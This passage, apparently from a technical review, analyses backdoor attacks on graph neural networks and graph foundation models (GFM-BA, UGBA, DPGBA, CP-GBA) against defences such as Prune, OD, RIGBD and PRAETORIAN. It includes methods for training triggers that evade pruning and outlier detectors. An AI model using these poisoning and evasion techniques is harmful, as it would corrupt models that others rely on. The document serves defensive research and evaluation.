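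The theorem also concerns a single model, so it doesn't show that a trigger found on one model will work on another. Suppose one model takes a number x and outputs x, while a second outputs x − 5. Both can produce any output, but to get 3, the first needs an input of 3 and the second needs 8. An attacker who studied only the first model would enter 3 into the second and get −2. CP-GBA's triggers may well transfer, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

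### When the attacker publishes the encoder

The attacker in CP-GBA knows the data but not the model. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents GFM-BA, in which the attacker pre-trains an encoder on several graphs and publishes it without knowing which graph or classes its users will have.

Without classes, the attacker can't link a trigger to a label, so GFM-BA links triggers to points in the encoder's output space. It computes a representation of every node in the pre-training graphs and selects 500 of them, called prototypes, by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. Because the prototypes are spread out, they should fall into many of the classes a user might later define.

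A small neural network then takes a node's features and a prototype, and outputs the features for a trigger of three connected nodes. It is trained mainly to move the node's representation towards the prototype and to keep the trigger's features similar to the node's. Once the user's system is running, the attacker tries triggers for several prototypes on it, checks the resulting labels, and keeps a trigger that produces the one they want. If each prototype had a one-in-seven chance of giving that label, this would take seven attempts on average. The strict black-box setting doesn't allow such queries.

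The phrase "backdoored encoder" is a little misleading here, because GFM-BA never changes the encoder's parameters. Luo and colleagues describe the weakness as already present, which makes it a "natural backdoor" in the terms of the survey by Yang, Li and Li. The attacker therefore may not need to be the publisher, since anyone with the parameters and pre-training graphs of an encoder published in good faith could apparently train the same triggers.

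Luo and colleagues tested GFM-BA on three graph foundation models. For each of five datasets, they pre-trained the models on the other four and adapted them with five labelled nodes per class. The table gives the ASR for a class the attacker chooses, with GFM-BA first and CrossBA second. Photo and Computers are networks of Amazon products that customers often buy together.

| Dataset | GCOPE | SAMGPT | MDGPT |
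|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.4% / 14.3% | 100% / 13.6% | 96.6% / 13.6% |
| CiteSeer | 89.1% / 16.7% | 100% / 16.7% | 99.4% / 15.4% |
| PubMed | 100% / 33.3% | 100% / 33.3% | 100% / 33.3% |
| Photo | 84.5% / 9.3% | 99.8% / 12.1% | 97.7% / 10.3% |
| Computers | 78.5% / 8.0% | 100% / 9.2% | 93.2% / 8.2% |

The gap is so wide because CrossBA sends triggered nodes to a single class that its attacker can't choose. When sending them to any single class counted as success, CrossBA scored 74% to 100% and GFM-BA 93% to 100%. Each CrossBA figure in the table equals its any-class rate divided by the number of classes. For example, the figure for GCOPE on Computers is 79.8% / 10. Much of GFM-BA's advantage therefore comes from extra access, because the trial queries let its attacker choose the class.

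### Does the attack survive fine-tuning?

If a user fine-tunes the published encoder, the changed parameters could make the triggers useless. In a preliminary test, Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning a GCN changed most parameters only slightly and a few much more, so they try to make the triggers independent of the parameters most likely to change.

The attacker doesn't have the user's graph, so GFM-BA blends pairs of pre-training graphs to imitate unfamiliar ones. It uses these blends to estimate which parameters matter most to the pre-training loss, then adds random noise to the top 20%. The trigger network is trained to keep working across five noisy versions of the encoder, with penalties for a high average loss and for large differences between the versions.

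These are the any-class ASRs after fine-tuning, with the change in percentage points in brackets:

| Model and dataset | CrossBA | GFM-BA |
|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 90.5% (−4.7) | 98.7% (−1.3) |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 87.4% (−9.4) | 96.0% (−4.0) |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 91.4% (−0.6) | 98.6% (−1.4) |
| MDGPT, Cora | 93.8% (−1.4) | 99.3% (−0.7) |
| MDGPT, Photo | 78.0% (−4.6) | 97.8% (−0.6) |
| MDGPT, Computers | 79.6% (−2.4) | 98.4% (−0.8) |

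GFM-BA's ASR dropped less in five of the six cases, but CrossBA also still worked fairly well. Its ASR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 to 17 points, so most of the differences between the two attacks' drops could be noise.

The test was also easy on the attack, since five labelled nodes per class give fine-tuning little information for changing the encoder. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels might move the encoder much further from the version on which the attacker trained the triggers. Luo and colleagues measured persistence only for the any-class attack, so it's unknown whether a trigger chosen before fine-tuning would still produce the same label afterwards.

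## What happens when the unseen target model is defended?

Most of the ASRs so far were measured on undefended models. A model's owner might clean the data before training or choose an architecture designed to resist attacks, and a black-box attacker can't check for either.

Several of the simple defences come from attack papers. Researchers introduce a defence, show that it stops earlier attacks, then present a new attack that gets past it. The new attacks often keep an ASR above 90% against the defence they were designed to evade, but they are much less reliable against others.

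### Deleting suspicious edges

Linked nodes in real graphs tend to have similar features, a property called homophily. For example, papers mostly cite other papers on the same subject. Triggers often break this pattern, and Dai and colleagues base two defences on that break.

The first, Prune, deletes the roughly 10% of edges whose two nodes' features have the lowest cosine similarity. If this removes the edge between a node and its trigger, message passing can no longer carry the trigger's features to the node. Prune+LD also discards the labels of the nodes on the deleted edges, because some of those labels may be false.

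They first tested both defences on OGB-arxiv with GraphSAGE and 2,400 poisoned nodes:

| Attack | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

GTA is the strongest attack when the target model is undefended, but the weakest when it has a defence. Its generator is trained only to make the attack succeed, not to keep a trigger's features similar to those of the node it attaches to.

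In the main experiments, which average over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, Prune cut GTA's ASR from 75.0% to 0.01% on OGB-arxiv and from 88.6% to zero on Flickr. It left 17.6% on Cora and 28.1% on Pubmed, but most of that probably comes from the model assigning ordinary nodes to the target class at its usual rate, rather than from the triggers. Under Prune+LD, all three older attacks scored about 22% on Pubmed and 16% to 18% on Cora, and such different attacks would be unlikely to agree so closely if their triggers were causing most of the remaining ASR.

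On clean graphs, where there is no attack, Prune lowered accuracy by about three points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, though not on Pubmed.

### Architectures that resist attacks

An owner can also choose a more robust GNN. RobustGCN and GNNGuard are two common choices, and both predate the work on Prune.

RobustGCN represents each node as a normal distribution, whereas a GCN uses a single vector. It gives less weight to neighbours with high variance, which should limit the damage from abnormal ones. GNNGuard weights each neighbour by the cosine similarity between its representation and the node's own. It is therefore similar to Prune, but it adjusts edge weights during training as well as deleting edges between dissimilar nodes.

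*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) tested GTA against GNNGuard and RobustGCN. GNNGuard reduced GTA's attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but only to 40% on Cora and 27% on Pubmed. RobustGCN barely helped, with ASRs of 71% on OGB-arxiv and 85% to 93% on the other three datasets.

### UGBA adds a similarity penalty

To get past Prune, UGBA trains its trigger generator with an extra penalty:

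penalty = sum over nodes v, and over the edges (j, k) of v's trigger, of max(0, T − cos(x_j, x_k))

Here x_j and x_k are the features of the two nodes on an edge, and T is the lowest similarity the attacker wants to allow. The trigger's edges include the one that attaches it to v. The generator then minimises

attack loss + β × penalty

where β sets how much the penalty matters. Suppose T is 0.8 and a trigger has three edges with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The first edge costs nothing, the other two cost 0.1 and 0.3, and the total is 0.4. Once every edge reaches 0.8, the penalty is zero and the generator can concentrate on the attack.

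With this penalty, UGBA averaged 93.1% on OGB-arxiv under Prune and 91.0% under Prune+LD. These are its ASRs by architecture, with Prune first and Prune+LD second:

| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.6% / 99.6% | 99.6% / 94.4% | 99.6% / 92.0% |
| Pubmed | 93.0% / 92.3% | 91.0% / 91.6% | 94.6% / 95.3% |
| Flickr | 99.9% / 96.6% | 98.9% / 97.1% | 72.2% / 96.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 94.0% / 93.5% | 89.7% / 84.6% | 95.5% / 94.8% |

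The attack is weakest against GAT on Flickr under Prune, where the ASR averages 72.2% with a standard deviation of 27.5 points over five runs. A spread that wide means at least one run had an ASR of about 45% or less, which can't be seen from the published Flickr average of 90.3%.

Prune probably didn't cause the whole drop, though. Prune+LD deletes the same edges and also some labels, yet UGBA reached 96.7% against it. GAT was also the least predictable target without a defence, so a few unlucky training runs may explain much of the result.

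Pruning can help an attacker. On Flickr, UGBA's ASR against GCN rose from 96.9% without a defence to 99.9% with Prune. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which attacks graphs with several kinds of nodes, also found that Prune made its backdoor more effective on one dataset. This is probably because Prune deletes genuine edges but leaves a well-disguised trigger in place. If a layer averages a node's features with those of four genuine neighbours and one trigger node, the trigger node's weight is 1/6. If Prune removes two of the genuine neighbours, that weight rises to 1/4.

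### Outlier detection

UGBA's penalty doesn't limit the length of a trigger's feature vectors, and *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* confirms that these vectors contain abnormally large values. Models learn an abnormal trigger more easily than an ordinary one, so a generator with no limit on vector length tends to produce large features.

The defence it proposes is outlier detection (OD), which uses an existing method called DOMINANT. DOMINANT is based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It trains on the poisoned graph to rebuild each node's features and connections. Because most nodes are clean, it rebuilds ordinary nodes well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. The defender removes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors before training the GNN. At test time, the defender applies the same error cutoff to all nodes, including newly attached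 trigger nodes, and removes those above it.

In these tests, OD reduced the attack success rates of GTA and UGBA to 0.0% on all four datasets and all three architectures. Without a defence, they had averaged 88% to 98%. OD left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

However, a rate of exactly zero is suspicious, because even if OD removes every trigger, a model with 85% accuracy on Pubmed's three classes should still assign some nodes to the target class. The calculation may count every removed trigger as a failed attack, whatever the model then predicts. OD clearly works against these triggers, but the zeros aren't directly comparable with GTA's 28.1% under Prune.

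### DPGBA trains against a detector

DPGBA, from the same work, is designed to get past OD. It uses the same kind of generator and surrogate model as UGBA, but adds a detector that learns to tell triggers from real nodes, and trains the generator to fool it. Both networks share one objective:

L_D = sum over real nodes v of log D(v) + sum over triggers g of log(1 − D(g))

D is the detector's estimate of the probability that its input is real. Training adjusts the detector to increase L_D and the generator to decrease it. Suppose the detector gives a real node 0.9 and a trigger 0.2. With natural logarithms, L_D is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator changes the trigger so that the detector gives it 0.6, L_D falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.02. The detector must then learn another difference between real nodes and triggers.

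Each round has three steps:

1. Train the surrogate for one step on the poisoned graph.
2. Train the detector for 20 steps on real nodes and the current triggers.
3. Adjust the generator for one step to make the attack succeed and the triggers look real.

Real graphs contain outliers, which the generator could learn to imitate. The attacker therefore runs DOMINANT on the clean graph first and gives the detector only the real nodes that DOMINANT reconstructs well.

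Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for a model to learn. To compensate, DPGBA rewards triggers that give the nodes carrying them similar representations, close to those of the target class. It also weights each node by exp(−p), where p is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target class, so nodes that are hard to attack count more. A node with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.41.

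These are DPGBA's ASRs, with no defence first and OD second:

| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.7% / 94.4% | 95.3% / 91.2% | 97.1% / 96.0% | 96.7% / 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 92.3% / 91.2% | 91.8% / 91.0% | 93.8% / 93.3% | 92.6% / 91.8% |
| Flickr | 98.8% / 96.0% | 94.8% / 93.3% | 95.7% / 95.1% | 96.4% / 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.6% / 93.2% | 94.2% / 91.8% | 95.4% / 92.1% | 95.1% / 92.4% |

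OD never lowers the attack's success rate by more than about four points, and the results hardly depend on the architecture. However, DPGBA had a larger attack budget than UGBA had in its own tests. It poisoned 565 nodes in OGB-arxiv, where UGBA poisoned 160, and twice as many as UGBA in Flickr.

Most of this success seems to come from a learned backdoor. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* ran the clean-target control missing for TRAP and UGBA. Against a clean GCN, DPGBA's ASR was 34.7% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, far below the rates for poisoned models. The Cora figure suggests that some attacks would succeed even after a perfect clean-up of the training data, though part of it may come from nodes that already belonged to the target class.

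### How much does the attacker know about the defence?

Officially, UGBA's attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or whether it has a defence. But the penalty in UGBA controls the cosine similarity of linked nodes' features, which is exactly what Prune measures. The attacker's threshold is also at least as high as the defender's on every dataset:

| Dataset | Similarity below which Prune deletes an edge | UGBA's threshold T |
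|---|---|---|
| Cora | about 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pubmed | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Flickr | about 0.4 | 0.5 |
| OGB-arxiv | about 0.8 | 0.8 |

When Dai and colleagues varied T against Prune+LD, they found that it had to exceed the defender's own cutoffs, 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. They attribute the difference to the higher similarity of linked nodes in OGB-arxiv and suggest setting T from the dataset's average similarity. An attacker with the training data could do that without knowing the cutoff, but would still have to guess that the defender compares features by cosine similarity.

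The match is just as close for DPGBA, where the attacker uses DOMINANT to choose typical nodes and the defender uses it to find unusual ones. Both sides therefore share a definition of "normal", although the attacker doesn't optimise directly against the defence because the trained detector is a separate network.

*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* also tested DPGBA against five other outlier detectors, and the attack's ASR stayed between 90.9% and 98.6%. This is decent evidence that the triggers aren't fitted to DOMINANT alone. But at least three of the five, like DOMINANT, combine a GNN with an autoencoder, so they may well make similar mistakes. The results are for a GCN target, the same architecture as the surrogate.

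For the test against Prune, the researchers added UGBA's similarity penalty to the DPGBA attack, which then reached 88.6% to 94.7%. The attacker in that experiment in effect knew which defence to expect. CP-GBA, which Liu and Li also tested against Prune, has a similar penalty built in.

The experiments are still fair to the defences, because checks for dissimilar neighbours and unusual features are obvious precautions, and an owner should assume that a competent attacker will prepare for them. The results are good evidence that Prune and OD fail against such an attacker, but much weaker evidence that the attacks would beat a defence chosen without the attacker's knowledge.

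The tests on robust architectures don't fill this gap. UGBA reached 99.9% on Flickr and 96.9% on OGB-arxiv against GNNGuard, but GNNGuard also relies on cosine similarity, so a trigger made to pass Prune has a good chance of passing it. RobustGCN uses a different principle, but it didn't stop GTA either, so an attack can get past it without disguising its trigger.

### Defences the attacker didn't expect

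A better test is to run each attack against a defence designed for the other. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025) did this in *Backdoor or Manipulation?* while evaluating their own defence, with GCN as the base architecture and three runs per result. They also included SoftMedian, a robust GNN that neither attack was designed to beat.

SoftMedian finds the median of each feature among a node and its neighbours, then takes an average that gives less weight to nodes far from the median. If three nodes have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a trigger node has 1.0, the median is 0.25, so the trigger gets much less than the 25% weight it would have in a plain average.

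| Attack and defence | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, none | 98.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| UGBA, Prune | 97.0% | 93.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| UGBA, OD | 36.0% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
| UGBA, SoftMedian | 29.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 53.1% |
| DPGBA, none | 89.6% | 90.7% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| DPGBA, OD | 95.0% | 88.7% | 10.9% | 98.3% |
| DPGBA, Prune | 93.8% | 53.8% | 65.0% | 21.3% |
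| DPGBA, SoftMedian | 31.7% | 21.7% | 99.1% | 39.6% |

Each attack mostly beats the defence it was designed for and does much worse against the others. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's ASR is 98.3% under OD but only 21.3% under Prune, presumably because Feng and colleagues ran it without the added similarity penalty. SoftMedian roughly halves UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv and reduces it much further on the other datasets. However, some attacks still succeed against defences they weren't designed for, such as DPGBA, which reaches 99.1% against SoftMedian on Flickr.

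Some of the averages come from runs with very different results. UGBA averages 64.1% under OD with a standard deviation of 36.6 points, and DPGBA averages 65.0% under Prune with a standard deviation of 45.2 points. With three runs, these averages show little more than that the attack sometimes works.

UGBA's results under OD are also far from the zeros reported earlier. The larger attack budget may explain this. Feng and colleagues allowed the attacker to poison 3% of the nodes in OGB-arxiv and 5% in the other graphs. With three-node triggers, the trigger nodes could amount to 9% or 15% of the original graph, and a filter that removes only 3% of nodes would miss most of them. Feng and colleagues don't give their filter's cutoff, so this is only a guess.

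Results for the same attack and defence can differ widely even without such an obvious cause. Dai and colleagues report an ASR of 99.2% for UGBA against RobustGCN on Flickr, while *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports 32.2%, even though the attacker in the latter poisoned twice as many nodes. The latter's results for UGBA under Prune match the original averages on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv to two decimal places, in both ASR and clean accuracy. These figures were probably reused from the original, so the runs by Feng and colleagues better confirm that UGBA gets past Prune.

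UGBA's penalty also does nothing to counter fine-tuning. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) tested UGBA on GraphCLIP, a graph foundation model. In one setting, UGBA's ASR was 68.9% without a defence and 68.2% under Prune, but 16.2% after the defender fine-tuned the prompt on clean data. Clean accuracy rose from 57.5% to 73.1%. The defender needs trusted labelled data, which may be hard to get if the attacker has poisoned the only source.

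Defenders can also be wrong about the kind of trigger they face. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that most graph defences, including Prune and OD, assume that the trigger is an attached subgraph. CGBA instead changes the features of existing nodes, so it adds no edges for Prune to find. Prune might still delete some of a node's genuine edges if the new features make it look unlike its neighbours, but the trigger would remain in the node's features.

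## Do training-time defences work for models they were not tuned on?

Prune and OD delete suspicious edges or nodes before training, so the owner can train any architecture on the remaining graph, under any training paradigm. RobustGCN and GNNGuard work inside the model instead. RobustGCN is itself an architecture, so an owner who prefers another one loses its protection. GNNGuard can be built into other GNNs, but it adjusts edge weights during training, so the owner has to build it into each new model.

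Three newer defences fall between these two types: RIGBD (*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*), PRAETORIAN (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*) and CoGBD (*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*). All three use one model, the detector, to find poisoned nodes, then train a second model with a special loss that weakens the trigger. The list of suspicious nodes would work with any architecture. But the loss works through labels, so it can't change an encoder that learns without labels or one that the owner has frozen.

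To test a defence on unseen models, a researcher would keep the detector fixed and change only the protected model. Few of the tests clearly do this:

| Defence | What finds the trigger | Protected model | Varied separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | Feature similarity, no model | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT | Yes |
| OD | An autoencoder | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT | Yes |
| RIGBD | A GCN that ignores each node's own features | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT | Unclear |
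| PRAETORIAN | A GAT autoencoder and a GAT classifier | GCN | Apparently only the detector |
| CoGBD | A GCN autoencoder | GCN in the main tests | Not in the main tests |

### How RIGBD finds poisoned nodes

Cutting the edge between a poisoned node and its trigger should sharply change a backdoored model's prediction for that node, much more than cutting an ordinary edge would.

RIGBD first trains a model on the poisoned graph and records its prediction p(v) for each labelled node v. It then drops every edge with probability β, records the new prediction, and repeats this K times from the original graph. Each node gets an instability score:

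s(v) = sum over k from 1 to K of KL( p(v), p_k(v) )

Here p_k(v) is the prediction in round k. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Take a poisoned node with five ordinary edges and one trigger edge, and use the default settings of β = 0.5 and K = 20. Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 95% whenever the trigger is attached and 5% otherwise, whichever ordinary edges survive. A typical round keeps about three of the six edges. If the trigger edge is one of them, the prediction doesn't change and the round adds nothing. If it isn't, the round adds

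0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65

The trigger edge disappears in about half the rounds, so the node's score is about 26. (In one round out of 64, all six edges disappear, and RIGBD then restores them.) If a clean node has six ordinary edges and the probability of its top class falls from 95% to 90% in every round, each round adds only 0.017, for a total of 0.33.

Removing one edge at a time would also expose this trigger. But an attacker can attach the trigger with two edges, so that it stays connected when either one is removed. Random dropping removes both in about a quarter of the rounds, which still gives a score of about 13. Random dropping is also much faster, taking 0.09 seconds for ten rounds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 42.6 seconds for testing edges individually.

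The detector is a GCN with one change, which is that each layer combines only the neighbours' representations and leaves out the node's own. If a node counted itself, it would carry more weight after losing half its neighbours, and even clean predictions would drift. Without that term, a random half of the neighbours has the same average as all of them in expectation. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* proves this for one layer and bounds how far a clean node's representation can stray:

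P( distance ≥ t ) ≤ 2M × exp( −d t² / (2ρ²B²M) )

M is the number of features, d the number of remaining neighbours, B the largest feature value, and ρ measures how much the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The bound gets tighter as d grows, but it is too loose to help with small neighbourhoods. For a Cora node with five neighbours, and with t, ρ and B all equal to 1, the bound is about 2,860, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

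The measurements are more convincing. With ten rounds on Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbours scored 0.5 to 0.7 on average, while nodes poisoned by UGBA scored 12.7. The gap was narrower on Wisconsin, a graph whose linked nodes tend to differ, where clean nodes averaged 0.6 to 1.9 and poisoned nodes averaged 6.1.

### How RIGBD removes the trigger's effect

RIGBD sorts the labelled nodes by score and assumes the top node's label is the target class. It then moves down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats every node above them as suspicious. For example, if T is the target class and the labels are T, T, T, A, T, T, B, A, it treats the first six nodes as suspicious, including one with label A.

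With this rule, the owner doesn't need to know how many nodes the attacker poisoned. But if the top-ranked node is clean, RIGBD may choose the wrong target class and defend against a backdoor that doesn't exist.

RIGBD then trains a new model from scratch to minimise

sum over suspects of log f_t(v) + sum over the other labelled nodes of loss( f(v), y_v )

where f_t(v) is the probability the model gives the target class. The first term falls as that probability falls. The suspects keep their triggers, so the model learns to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. Triggers that the detector missed usually resemble the ones it found, so they lose their effect too.

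Much of the reduction in ASR comes from this second stage. With one weak setting (β = 0.1 and K = 2) on OGB-arxiv, the defence found only 17.4% of the nodes that DPGBA had poisoned, yet the final ASR was 1.86%. Deleting the same nodes and training normally left an ASR of about 80%.

As a side effect, a model that treats the trigger as evidence against the target class may misclassify nodes that belong to that class when they carry the trigger. An attacker could exploit this, for instance by attaching the trigger to a competitor's genuine account to make it look fake. Standard ASR doesn't count this as a successful attack.

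### RIGBD's own results by architecture

These are the ASRs from *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, without a defence first and with RIGBD second:

| Dataset and attack | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GTA | 99.0% / 0.00% | 77.0% / 0.02% | 100% / 0.18% |
| Cora, UGBA | 98.8% / 0.01% | 100% / 0.04% | 97.3% / 0.44% |
| Cora, DPGBA | 97.7% / 0.01% | 91.1% / 0.04% | 93.5% / 0.26% |
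| Pubmed, GTA | 93.1% / 0.01% | 89.8% / 0.08% | 99.9% / 0.00% |
| Pubmed, UGBA | 96.4% / 0.01% | 100% / 0.30% | 99.1% / 0.02% |
| Pubmed, DPGBA | 98.6% / 0.03% | 93.8% / 0.01% | 91.8% / 0.06% |
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 75.3% / 0.01% | Out of memory | 93.7% / 0.09% |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 98.8% / 0.01% | Out of memory | 94.7% / 0.06% |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 95.6% / 0.00% | Out of memory | 99.5% / 0.03% |

RIGBD stopped every attack on every architecture tested and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 1.2 points. It is unclear from the experiments whether the detector changed with the protected model. The published algorithm allows any GNN as the second (protected) model, so the detector may have remained a GCN throughout. If it did, these were proper tests on unseen architectures.

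The attacks clearly failed, but the exact decimals are doubtful. On Cora, about 270 test nodes carry triggers, so a single success across five runs would give an average ASR of 0.07%. Values such as 0.01% can't be ordinary averages over five runs.

### The same defence in the CP-GBA tests

Liu and Li tested RIGBD, Prune and OD on supervised, contrastive and prompt-learning targets, and the results look completely different. These are average ASRs with no defence, Prune, OD and RIGBD, in that order:

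| Dataset | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63 / 47 / 47 / 21% | 44 / 48 / 49 / 22% | 96 / 96 / 96 / 89% |
| PubMed | 70 / 63 / 69 / 39% | 67 / 68 / 67 / 45% | 96 / 97 / 96 / 90% |
| Facebook | 65 / 77 / 73 / 47% | 48 / 51 / 53 / 39% | 94 / 95 / 95 / 88% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70 / 66 / 55 / 42% | 73 / 69 / 66 / 60% | 92 / 91 / 91 / 91% |

RIGBD is the strongest of the three defences here, but it leaves UGBA with an ASR of 21% to 47% and DPGBA with 22% to 60%. In its own tests, it had reduced both rates to almost zero. It barely affects CP-GBA.

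On Cora, much of the older attacks' remaining success may be ordinary classification error. Under RIGBD, SBA and GTA had success rates of 17% and 20%, close to the 14% expected by chance. Ordinary error can't explain DPGBA's 60% success rate on OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes and where SBA's rate was 15%.

Training-time defences may work less well on models they were not tuned on. RIGBD's loss can adjust a whole supervised network, but in a contrastive or prompt-learning model it can adjust only the classifier and perhaps the prompt.

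This can't be the whole explanation for CP-GBA, however, because its reported averages are 88% to 91%. If RIGBD had reduced the attack's success rate to zero on every supervised target, the average would be at most 67% with the three paradigms weighted equally, and lower still with the models weighted equally. CP-GBA must therefore have succeeded against RIGBD on some supervised models too.

OD reduced UGBA's success to zero in its original tests, but UGBA kept 47% to 73% in Liu and Li's tests. The target models also seem unlikely to explain this difference, because OD cleans the graph before training and should therefore remove the same triggers whatever the training paradigm. Liu and Li's version of OD was probably less strict, or their version of the attack was harder to detect.

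CP-GBA's design may still help it withstand training-time defences. Its triggers start as real subgraphs from around target-class nodes, so a model that learns not to associate them with that class might also misclassify genuine members. Training the triggers through a prompt doesn't seem to explain the resistance, because RIGBD was nearly as ineffective when Liu and Li trained them on other surrogates. RIGBD lowered the ASR by at most 5.7 points for any of the seven surrogates, including a supervised GCN.

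### Can configuration explain the gap?

Two other groups have run RIGBD with a GCN as the protected model, so their results show how much it varies without any change of architecture. These are the ASRs that remained under RIGBD:

| Dataset and attack | RIGBD's own tests | PRAETORIAN tests | CoGBD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, UGBA | 0.0% | 92.5% | 13.2% |
| PubMed, UGBA | 0.0% | 95.5% | 11.8% |
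| Flickr, UGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cora, DPGBA | 0.0% | 75.5% | 12.4% |
| PubMed, DPGBA | 0.0% | 95.9% | 1.6% |
| Flickr, DPGBA | 0.0% | 85.7% | 9.8% |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 0.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% |

The differences are as large as the gap in Liu and Li's results. Most of that gap could therefore come from how each group set up the attack and the defence, rather than from the training paradigm.

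Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute RIGBD's poor results to its sensitivity to attack strength. When they cut UGBA's poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and lowered the pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the ASR under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. Because they changed both settings at once, it's unclear which one mattered. They also suggest that dense triggers survive random edge dropping because they have so many connections. That might explain failures against strong attacks, but in their example RIGBD failed against a weaker one.

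The number of poisoned nodes doesn't fully explain the disagreement. All three groups poisoned 160 nodes in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv, but their DPGBA results on these datasets range from 0% to 86%. On Cora, DPGBA's ASR was 0.05% in RIGBD's own tests with ten poisoned nodes, compared with 75.5% in the PRAETORIAN tests.

The rule for choosing the target class may be partly responsible. A run in which a clean node ranks first could fail completely while another run succeeds, which would fit the many values near 0% or 95% in the table. Tuning may also contribute. Liu and Li, like Yang, Tang and colleagues, chose settings on a validation set. Clean validation nodes can be used to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy, but not how many triggers still work, so two careful groups could easily choose defences of very different strength.

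### PRAETORIAN looks for two kinds of influence

Yang, Tang and colleagues start from the idea that a trigger must strongly affect the node it attacks. An attacker can achieve this with several trigger nodes that work together or with a few very influential ones, so PRAETORIAN checks for both.

The first check uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. It hides the features of 10% of the nodes and rebuilds them from their surroundings, with the loss

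( 1 − cos(x, x′) )³

for a node with features x and reconstruction x′. The node's internal-correlation score is 1 divided by this loss. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.001 and the score is 1,000. With a similarity of 0.5, the score is only 8. OD looks for nodes that are hard to rebuild, whereas PRAETORIAN looks for nodes that are suspiciously easy to rebuild, because trigger nodes that form a regular pattern help to predict one another.

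For the second check, PRAETORIAN trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features at a time, and measures how much the predictions for that node's neighbours change. The average change is the node's external-influence score.

Each check misses attacks that the other catches, as the ASRs on OGB-arxiv show:

| Attack | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
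|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.03% | 48.6% | 0.03% |
| GTA | 96.0% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 0.16% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 0.02% | 92.7% | 0.00% |

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the edges, so that a suspicious trigger also raises the score of the labelled node it is attached to. It then looks for a large gap near the top of the ranking. If the scores don't separate into two groups, it does nothing, which should prevent false alarms on clean graphs. It also ignores any group of fewer than five suspects with the same label. An attacker who poisoned only four nodes would therefore go undetected, although so few might not be enough to create a backdoor.

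Finally, PRAETORIAN trains a two-layer GCN on the graph without the suspects, while also teaching it not to assign the target class to poisoned nodes and their triggers. Across four attacks and four datasets, the average ASR fell from 85.0% to 0.55%, with a maximum of 3.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. Removing the suspects without the extra training left an average ASR of 66%, so cleaning the data alone was again not enough.

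Yang, Tang and colleagues also prove that a strong trigger must have a strong effect through individual nodes, combinations of nodes, or both. They divide the trigger's total effect into these two parts, so if the total is at least Θ, one part must be at least Θ/2. This is true of any quantity with two parts. It doesn't guarantee that PRAETORIAN's scores measure those parts well, so support for the scores comes from the experiments.

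### Changing PRAETORIAN's detector

PRAETORIAN normally uses GAT to find triggers and GCN as the protected model. For a test on Cora, Yang, Tang and colleagues tried three architectures, with these final ASRs:

| Attack | GAT | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.1% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GTA | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 0.9% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| DPGBA | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The GAT results are identical to the main results, where the protected model is a GCN, so the architecture in the table seems to be the detector's, with GCN still protected in every case. The test shows that the method doesn't depend heavily on using GAT as the detector, though GIN made more mistakes. Against DPGBA, about three in ten of the labelled nodes GIN flagged were clean.

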